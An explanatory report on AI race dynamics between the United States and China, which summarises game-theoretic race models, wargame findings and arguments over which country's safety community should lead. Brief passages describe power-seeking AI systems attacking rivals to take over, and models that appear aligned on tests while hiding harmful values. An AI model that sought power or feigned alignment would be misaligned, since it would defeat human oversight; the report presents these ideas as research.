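# Which country should build advanced AI first? Rival powers, safety expertise and the risk of a race

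## The question and where it came from

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly everything a human mind can do, and their governments increasingly treat the result as a matter of national power. People who worry about the dangers of such systems often hold two views. The first is that catastrophe is more likely when several powers are close to success at the same time, because each then has a reason to hurry and skimp on precautions. The second is that if somebody has to be first, it should be the country whose researchers have studied the dangers longest, which in practice means the United States, with Britain as its partner, and not China.

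The two views are hard to reconcile, because if rivalry is the danger, a country that sets out to win adds to it. Many people reject one view or both. Some want democracies to lead for reasons unrelated to safety research, and some think no country should try to win.

### The terms

The term *transformative AI* comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It referred to AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people misunderstood the definition. To show how high a bar it sets, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The changes that followed the Industrial Revolution were much larger than those caused by the Black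 Death or the two world wars. The definition is still imprecise, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale. Below, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Unlike transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI with human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, requires only most cognitive work. This report uses the looser definition, AI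 that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs.

They also describe how AGI could quickly turn into superintelligence. AI systems help with AI research, which produces better AI systems that help even more. If this loop runs fast, a country that is slightly ahead might soon be far ahead, so some strategists think a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement, production and use.

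*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Other definitions are wider. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, the intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Under the narrow definition, a perfectly aligned system can do terrible things if its developers want it to.

*Loss of control* is an outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption to leave humans without control even if no AI system gained it. Most people instead picture a machine that seizes power.

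An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open release also shrinks a developer's *lead*, the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Chinese companies supply many of these models, so the range gives a rough first idea of the American lead.

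The remaining term to define is *race*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *AI race* uses the word for any competition between teams to develop advanced AI first, and describes that competition as winner-take-all. This report uses it more narrowly, for competition in which each developer's speed depends on fear of being overtaken. Two companies that both work as fast as they can because customers are paying them are competing, but they are not racing in this sense. The distinction matters in practice because one rival's promise to slow down can calm a race but does not reduce customer demand.

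### Two meanings of "multipolar"

Writers on AI use *multipolar* for two situations. In one, several rivals are developing advanced AI and none has yet succeeded. In the other, advanced AI exists, and several powerful systems, or several owners of such systems, share the world. The question of which country should build it first is mostly about rival developers before anyone succeeds, so from here on "multipolar" has that meaning unless otherwise noted. The rivals need not be countries, and three companies in California that fear one another also make a multipolar scenario.

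A world is *unipolar*, the opposite of multipolar, when one actor, human or AI, is so far ahead that no other can check it. An older term for the extreme case is *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton is attractive mainly because it could end arms races, but it is also very dangerous because nothing outside it can correct it. There would be no rival state to overtake it or offer its people somewhere to flee.

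What happens among the developers partly decides what the world looks like afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, built a simple model of the connection. They imagine AI systems that seek power, the earliest of which wants to disable the rest. Write A for the time the leading system needs to mount an attack, D for the time the next one needs to mount a defence, and L for the lag between them. The leader wins, and the outcome is unipolar, whenever

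A < L + D.

The inequality favours the attacker because the follower has to make up its lag before its defence can take effect. In the model, a unipolar outcome is almost certain when the average lag is 60 units of time, the average attack time is 6 and the average defence time is 3. If the average lag is 15 and the average attack time is 30, with the same defence time, the probability drops to about 0.3 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

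Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather see several superintelligences than one. If, for example, each new system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values, a single victor would probably not share them. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would, and humans might survive in a coalition with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war between the systems could kill people as bystanders. Their argument also assumes that each system's values are independent of the others', which looks doubtful if rival developers train their systems in much the same way and so make the same mistakes.

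Still, the model shows a conflict that runs through the whole subject. A big lead might ease the pressure on the leader and leave time for precautions, but it also makes it easier for one system or one government to end up in charge of everyone.

### Who has studied AI safety, and since when

The preference for the United States rests on the claim that the *AI safety community* is older there. This community consists of the researchers, institutes, company teams and officials who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

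AI safety research began in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which started in the Bay Area in 2000 under another name, came to focus on the mathematics of how a very capable agent should reason and decide. In Oxford, Bostrom was already listing the university's Future of Humanity Institute as his affiliation in his 2005 paper on singletons. For years, philosophers and a few mathematicians did this work, with little connection to the systems that companies were building.

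*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compared the AI safety research agendas then in circulation, none of which came from China. MIRI had set out its mathematical programme in 2014. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere followed in 2016, and researchers at the London company DeepMind in 2017, with agendas that turned the broad problems into ones a machine-learning team could work on. These included how to specify the right goal when a system may find a way to score well without doing what anyone wanted, and how to build a system that lets people correct it. The review also covered work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and at Everitt, Lea and Hutter's own university in Canberra.

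The same review reports a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences in 2015. Asian respondents expected AGI more than 30 years sooner than North American respondents did. "Asian" covers far more than China, and the sample is a small part of the field, but the result is evidence against attributing the gap to a lack of interest in AGI across Asia.

Governments became involved in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and both Britain and the United States announced public AI safety institutes. The countries at the summit also commissioned the series of scientific reports that Bengio and colleagues continue.

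A start date for China is harder to determine. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its partners issued the Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged continuing research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Because these were principles and not a research programme, 2019 may be too early a date for comparable work. Chinese researchers are now visible in the field. Five of the fourteen people who steered the *Singapore Consensus* came from Chinese universities, laboratories and safety organisations.

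The claim "studied longest" is true, but the size of the head start depends on the starting point. The Beijing principles came fourteen years after the Oxford institute's 2005 paper but only three years after the first company agenda, and the company work is closest to what a developer would use. The community was also never only American, as there were early groups in Oxford, London and Canberra. The Oxford institute closed in 2024. Most of these groups don't build frontier systems, so their age is evidence of what a country's experts know, but only indirect evidence of what its developers will do.

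### How rivalry became a worry

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known statement of the fear that competition will make AI development less safe. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28* describes a race in which several projects are close to success and the first to finish gets most of the benefit. Each project's performance depends on its ability and luck, minus what it gives up by taking precautions. Each can therefore improve its odds of winning by dropping precautions, and when they all do so, every project becomes less safe. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this reasoning into a formal model.

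The summary adds, as a correction, that even a selfish project has some reason to be careful, because it gains nothing if its system destroys the world. Competition is therefore likely to push safety below the level people would want, but not necessarily to zero. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose reply appears in the same post, went further and doubted the trade-off itself, because safety work may make a system more capable if customers reward reliable products or if AI needs long contact with people to be useful. Bostrom's own remedy was early collaboration under a "common good principle", by which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

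Bostrom's "projects" could belong to companies or states. A state project became a concrete prospect in July 2017, when China's government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Within four months, two Cambridge researchers had written a warning. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separated the risks of an actual race, such as cut corners and a greater chance of conflict, from the risks of merely talking as if there were one. Such talk can start a race, because governments that believe they are in one begin to act accordingly.

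A 2018 article in Defense One argued that AI was strategically important well beyond its use in weapons, and that the United States, unlike China, had yet to put forward a strategy of its own. Hogarth's *AI Nationalism*, from the same year, described how faster progress in machine learning could unsettle relations between states. Rendall and colleagues recount that by 2024 an American congressional commission was recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In September 2026 President Trump joined a public quarrel over whether to rein in AI, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues) and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

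### Three questions in one

People who ask which country should be first are usually asking three things at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

Who is most likely to build the system safely? That depends on whether the developers can align it and keep control of it, and whether they are careful enough to stop when the tests look bad. The history of the safety community is relevant, as are the companies' habits and the laws they operate under.

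The safety community's history is of little help in judging which country would use the system well. If a government's superintelligence does exactly what its officials want, the engineers have succeeded completely, but everybody else's future depends on those officials. Elections, courts and a country's record abroad are relevant evidence of how they would act, while the quality of its safety research, good or bad, is not.

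Does trying to be first make either outcome worse? Even a country with the best engineers and the best constitution can do damage by rushing. Rendall and colleagues name three ways: it may lose the race it started, it may frighten a rival into war, or haste on both sides may leave nobody in control of the technology.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the safer country could make the world more dangerous by racing to build first. Suppose country X would build the system safely 90 percent of the time and country Y 80 percent of the time, and each is equally likely to get there first. The chance of a safe result is 85 percent. If X races and raises its chance of being first to 80 percent, the chance of a safe result rises to 88 percent, provided haste makes neither country more careless. But if the race lowers each country's chance of building safely by more than three percentage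 points, the chance of a safe result falls below the original 85 percent.

The three points are the shift in who gets there first (30 points) multiplied by the gap in safety between the two countries (10 points). A wider gap can justify more haste, though a narrow one justifies hardly any. Much therefore depends on how different the two countries are, how much a sprint would change who gets there first, and how hurrying affects the people who do it.

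## Why several developers at once may be more dangerous than one

Rivals who fear losing have a reason to drop precautions, as Bostrom argued in his book. How much safety they give up depends on how close the race is and how much they mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished in *AI and Society*, 2016) shows this with a mathematical model simple enough to work through by hand.

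### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

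A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for *enmity*, which is how much less a team values a rival's safe success than its own. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In this model, a team without rivals would always choose complete safety, because precautions only slow it down and it has nobody to outrun. Real developers without competitors might still be careless, not know how to make their systems safe, or abuse their power afterwards. The model leaves out these risks, so it describes only the damage that competition does and cannot show that one developer is better overall.

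### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by d. The leader picks a safety level s. The follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which lifts its score above the leader's. It would then have a safe AI of its own with a probability of almost s − d. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower gets the smaller prize of 1 − e with probability s. Overtaking pays when

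s − d > s(1 − e), that is, when s > d/e.

So the leader can sustain a safety level of at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent even though the leader stays ahead. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The follower would prefer that nearly 30 percent chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety level to 0.4.

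When enmity is below 1, the formula gives the best case. A team that expects to lose is no worse off if it drops its precautions, and if it drops them all, the leader has to lower its safety level to d to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, any level between 0.2 and 0.4 is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no team gains by changing its choice alone. The published formula gives 0.4.

Suppose the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1. The capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the leader's average lead is 1/(n + 1), or 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five. At full enmity the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

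These numbers show the direction of the effects and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, or found out how much a given precaution slows development. The second unknown affects the results a great deal. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 while safety still ranges from 0 to 1, skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less, and the chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity drops from 67 to 42 percent. If skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Brundage's old objection, that safety work can make a product better, implies that developers gain less by skipping precautions than the model assumes.

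### Two opposite policies

A government that accepts the formula can try to increase d by funding its own developers, guarding their secrets and keeping advanced chips away from the rival. Or it can try to reduce e, for which Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

Each policy tends to undo the other. Sharing discoveries shortens the lead, and withholding chips may convince the rival that it has a lot to fear from losing. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so that the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. An export ban doubles the lead to 0.4. If the ban also doubles enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.4 and the two countries are more hostile than before.

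Armstrong and colleagues treat the lead and the enmity as separate, fixed quantities, so their model cannot show which policy works better. They also assume the leading developer uses its entire lead for safety, which real developers may not do.

By the paper's formula, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the chance of disaster almost exactly as much as merging them into two teams would, from 83 percent to about 67 percent.

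### Whether rivals should know where they stand

The paper's most surprising result is that the danger in its model is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

Under complete ignorance, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the top of the range of capabilities. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. With n teams, lowering safety also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, safety is 1/2, compared with an average of 1/3 when everybody knows everything.

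The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| Teams | Top of capability range (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, but there is an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Such teams take risks when they are weak, so a disaster requires all of them to be weak, which becomes less likely as teams join. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. When all teams know each other's capability, two closely matched strong teams are enough to create danger, and adding teams always increases it.

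Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found openness less dangerous. In their model, the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and a race is more *decisive* when a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning by more. States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, because the highest score always wins in their model, which makes the race as decisive as possible. Whether openness would make an AI race safer therefore depends a good deal on how much a lead of a few months would improve a state's chance of winning.

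Ignorance about a rival is also dangerous, because a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into speed. The atomic bomb is the usual example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues recount that physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped to drive the project, but the Americans went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered.

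*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) extends the same disagreement to policy. Kreps thinks the dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot see what their rivals have and assume the worst. She would prefer development to be quick and visible, with published test results and known amounts of computing power. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because it makes developers cut corners.

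Kreps is mostly concerned with governments that blunder into war, and visibility may well help them avoid it. It helps less when a laboratory can see a rival catching up. She also has to assume moderate transparency, and concedes that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage. AI is hard to observe in any case because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it like planes or missiles.

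### When the follower is the greater danger

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states racing over time. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so the one behind can catch up. In every period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy what it has, in either a powerful but risky version or a weaker, safer one.

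A close race can be either more or less dangerous than a lopsided one. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very far behind, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so catching up raises the danger. A bitter enemy that is behind but still within reach uses it recklessly, because it has little chance of winning if it is careful. In that case, the danger falls if the follower draws level.

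Holding a hostile rival back could therefore make things worse if it moves the rival from level to only slightly behind. The policy would reduce the danger only if it pushed the rival so far back that gambling became pointless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, more hostility either raises the risk or has no effect, so on their account reducing hostility is the more dependable policy.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a cautious state uses a technology with a 2 percent chance of disaster and avoids a stronger version with a 30 percent chance. If research lowers the 30 percent to 10, the state may decide that the stronger version is now worth using, which would raise the chance of disaster from 2 to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but Stafford and colleagues derive the effect, which they call *risk compensation*. It disappears once the technology is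 safe enough, and sooner between bitter enemies, because they would have taken the risk anyway.

The same line of research suggests a possible way out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides do better by keeping this bargain than by breaking it, so nobody has to enforce it. When the rewards of being first are high, whether the bargain can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

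### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Some analysts simplify the problem to a choice each country makes between racing and holding back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma as its frame. According to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), this puzzle originated at RAND, a research organisation, in the 1950s. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Applied to AI, this means that each country races even if it is certain that the other will hold back.

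*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the situation is a different game, a *trust dilemma*, in which each side is content to hold back as long as it believes the other will. The paper accepts two common premises for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But it argues that if those premises are true, a race would also raise the risks of a great-power war, of losing control of the system and of ruining liberal democracy at home. A state that cares about survival should then prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone.

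The two games differ in one place. Here is how a country ranks the possible results, with 4 as the best:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Which row applies depends largely on how confident the country is that it can control what it builds. If a safe victory is worth 1, a disaster 0 and mutual restraint 0.7, racing alone beats restraint only when the chance of keeping control is above 70 percent. Two governments that disagree about that chance can therefore face different games. A government whose experts are confident they can control a superintelligence has more reason to race than one whose experts fear losing control.

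*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, also rejects the older view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes several versions of the race, then adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation.

A trust dilemma is still dangerous, because if each country doubts the other, both race, and the result is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma. But good evidence that the other side is keeping its word would be enough for a country to keep its own, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would need a penalty or a reward.

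### What happened when people played it out

Equations leave out bluffing, spying and elections. The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* includes some of these. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, some of it in secret, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results. Research advances through a series of technologies towards transformative AI, and when a team deploys such a system, dice help decide whether it is safe.

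Several teams often reached the top on the last turn. Each then rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough to ruin the outcome for everyone. Having many developers is therefore dangerous even if none of them rushes. Armstrong and colleagues' model omits this danger because only the winner's system affects the outcome. If five systems each had an independent 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all five were safe would be only 77 percent.

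Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, and then neglected it until the end. In almost every game, the facilitators gave the deploying team an explicit chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, though many players came from backgrounds where people worry about such things. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader.

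The games that went well almost always involved coordination between states, and sometimes a pause before AGI to check that systems were safe.

Players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end. When China won, the risk of an unsafe system was often as low as the players could make it. The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. But over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, particularly if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states.

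This is not evidence about the real Chinese government. Most players came from Europe and North America, and none of the listed in-person games took place in China. Many players were more comfortable playing Western roles, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that confident players portrayed their roles accurately. China's good record was also partly due to how its players worked together. Those playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually sat together and planned as one team, although nobody had told them to, while American companies often went behind their government's back. With only one obedient company, China in the game could coordinate much more easily than the real China could.

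The game's design partly determined some of the other results. The designers set it up so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early. The same three people designed the game, ran it, settled disputes and wrote up their impressions, and only 17 of the 43 games have written records. The refusal to delay is also less striking than it sounds, because a team that delays on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit.

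Role-play can still reveal moves that a modeller would not think of, and it can show that people who know about a danger may risk it anyway when they have an incentive to. It cannot show how often these things would happen. Other exercises cover less of the rivalry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the *Day After AGI* series, in which participants work through a crisis for the United States, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. This format is better suited to studying American decisions than Chinese ones.

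### Competition inside the chosen country

Even if everyone agreed that the United States should build advanced AI first, American companies would still compete with one another to do it. In the formal model, the leader worries about whichever team could profitably overtake it, and that team may be in the same country.

In one example, an American company leads another American company by 0.1 and a Chinese company by 0.3. Enmity is 0.5 between the two American companies and 1 between the leader and the Chinese company. The Chinese company alone would limit the leader's safety to 0.3 (0.3 divided by 1), but the American rival limits it to 0.2 (0.1 divided by 0.5). If the leader doubled its lead over the Chinese company, its safety would stay at 0.2. A merger or truce between the two American companies would raise it to 0.3.

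Brundage sees this kind of pressure in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which, he says, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also notes that outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that more experience with testing explains part of the change.

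A government could end the domestic race by combining the companies' work into a single national project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare this with leaving the companies alone. They work at MIRI and favour an internationally agreed halt over either option. A national project would make it easier to impose safeguards and keep dangerous systems from terrorists, and they rate its risk of misuse as low. But it would replace the race between companies with an arms race between countries. They rate the risk of losing control as high either way, and the risk of war as higher with a national project.

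China has the same problem. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent compete for customers and engineers, though this may not be a race in the narrow sense. Beijing may find it easier than Washington to merge its developers, as the Chinese team usually did in the games. When the American team tried something similar, it mostly ended up with a partnership in which the government defended the companies, and the companies often still decided when to deploy.

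## The case for the country whose researchers have studied AI safety longest

Somebody may win the race, however dangerous it is, and the *community argument* is that the winner should be the country whose researchers have studied AI safety longest. The clearest statement of this argument is a long comment in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong that was under way by April 2025. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the United States government.) The person who opened the discussion was neither American nor Chinese, and asked why prominent people in American AI treated it as an axiom that an American AGI would be better.

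The commenter thinks people should ask whether a nation's laboratories are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one. If a system doesn't follow its own makers' instructions, it won't follow the president's or the general secretary's either, so it hardly matters which of them is the better person. Most answers to the question of who should build advanced AI first compare the two governments. The commenter also tends to favour the United States on that comparison, while finding deep flaws in both countries.

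The commenter thinks a laboratory with no plan for aligning a superintelligence is less likely to align it, and that officials who see AI only as a source of growth or military power will probably make worse decisions at a critical moment. The commenter finds the United States' efforts badly lacking, but thinks more people there take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, including company heads and Pentagon advisers, and that discussing the problem makes people more likely to solve it.

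### The tests

To back this up, the commenter asks for Chinese counterparts of several things that the United States and Britain already have.

Staff at a government institute for AI safety can examine a new system themselves instead of relying on the company's account. China now has something similar. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading experts built. They call its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI, but saw substantial challenges ahead of it at home. We can infer little from its existence about whether a Chinese company would have to listen to it.

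The commenter also looks for independent groups such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Outsiders who earn nothing from a product launch find it easier to report bad news. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, keeps a database of Chinese safety research. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, part of a Cognitive Revolution podcast series, the database shows output growing from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. That is good evidence of active safety research in China, but it doesn't show that independent testers get to see Chinese models before release.

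The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported mounting evidence that Chinese scientists and policymakers share the concern about extreme AI risks voiced in the West by pioneers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It found that this concern had begun to gain force among China's leading technical experts. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts may speak up largely to join a global class of visionaries, especially if they are new to the subject and have little to say about it. However, it considers it quite unlikely that the warnings are mainly a trick to reassure foreigners.

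China does poorly on published company policies. Several American developers have published the safeguards they need before they build or release a model of a given ability, and the commenter doubted that any Chinese laboratory had published anything as detailed. A year later, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations, according to a count by the American developer Anthropic that The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) reports. But a published policy may not last. *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, points out that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

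The remaining test is whether employees resign or protest. People have left OpenAI over safety, Google employees opposed a Pentagon AI programme called Project Maven, and Microsoft employees opposed a headset for soldiers. The commenter asks whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory has done the same. Protests show that staff understand the dangers and feel free to speak, but also that their employer did something they thought wrong, so a long list of resignations counts both for and against a company. Opposition to military work is even weaker evidence, because it concerns how a company uses AI, not whether the company can align it.

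All these tests depend on what outsiders can see. *Nathan Goes to China* describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read and report on the American safety debate every day. But no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's top university. So an American who can't name any Chinese safety groups may never have read about them.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, describes a Chinese AI community that is more interested in practical applications than in AGI timelines or self-improving AI. If he is right, another reason China has fewer people studying how to control a superintelligence is that fewer people there are trying to build one. That would leave the country badly prepared if it later decided to try, but it would also make China less likely to build superintelligence first.

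The tests also leave out whether anyone could stop a dangerous project. The original poster of *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, another LessWrong discussion ("x risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction), expected that governments would at some point have to shut down or take over profitable and popular AI projects, but would not bet on the United States to do it.

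*China won't win the AI race* develops the same thought. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party, preoccupied with holding on to power, has good reason to treat a vast population of artificial geniuses as a threat, and is already involved in AI development. The American government is reluctant to interfere with private companies and might act only after a public outcry. On the other hand, Chinese officials may hide bad news from their superiors for fear of being seen as troublemakers, and the state would probably punish a whistleblower who went to the public. The paper is ambivalent about who should win but concedes that American laboratories put more time and care into safety, which is compatible with the view that Beijing would step in sooner.

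### What has to be true

One participant in the discussion of existential risk divided the safety case for an American victory into three claims: that humans can control a superintelligence built with current methods, that doing so takes a nontrivial amount of time and money, and that American laboratories are much more likely than Chinese ones to spend it. The participant found it reasonable to expect more care from the Americans, but thought control was unlikely to be possible at all.

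The case for the country whose researchers have studied AI safety longest holds only if safety knowledge matters when advanced AI is being built, that knowledge is hard to copy, and developers act on it. Helping that country lead must also not create more danger than it removes.

#### Knowledge has to matter at the moment of building

How much a country's experience in AI safety matters depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes three possibilities. If safety is easy, existing techniques are largely sufficient. If it is moderately hard, catastrophe is a real danger, but a big scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. If it is essentially impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI.

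A country's long history of safety research is valuable mainly if making AI safe is difficult but possible. If it is easy, a newcomer can use the known techniques and do about as well as the pioneers. If it is impossible, even the best-informed country will fail, and its researchers can help only by persuading people to stop.

An obvious objection to the community argument is that a country may have studied AI safety for 20 years and be no closer to solving the problem than a country that started last year. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that no one knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. Nearly three years later, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, still called AI training "far from perfect" and warned that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values.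 No method is yet known to align a superintelligence.

Defenders can reply that knowledge may reduce a risk without removing it, and may also help a developer see that it is in trouble. Anthropic gives the example of a model that appears aligned even on very hard tests. Anthropic thought it nearly impossible, without research into a model's inner workings, to tell whether such a model is safe or is clever enough to appear safe when it is not. Inexperienced developers might release the model because of its good test results, while experienced ones would at least know why those results were not enough.

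No one knows how much a country's longer experience with AI safety would help. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that a developer would have a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it spent about 5 percent more on safety than its short-term commercial interest required, but by this he meant that the risk of takeover might still be 50 percent. If a careful country can expect the same odds, they are poor, though they may still be better than a careless country's.

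#### It has to be hard to copy

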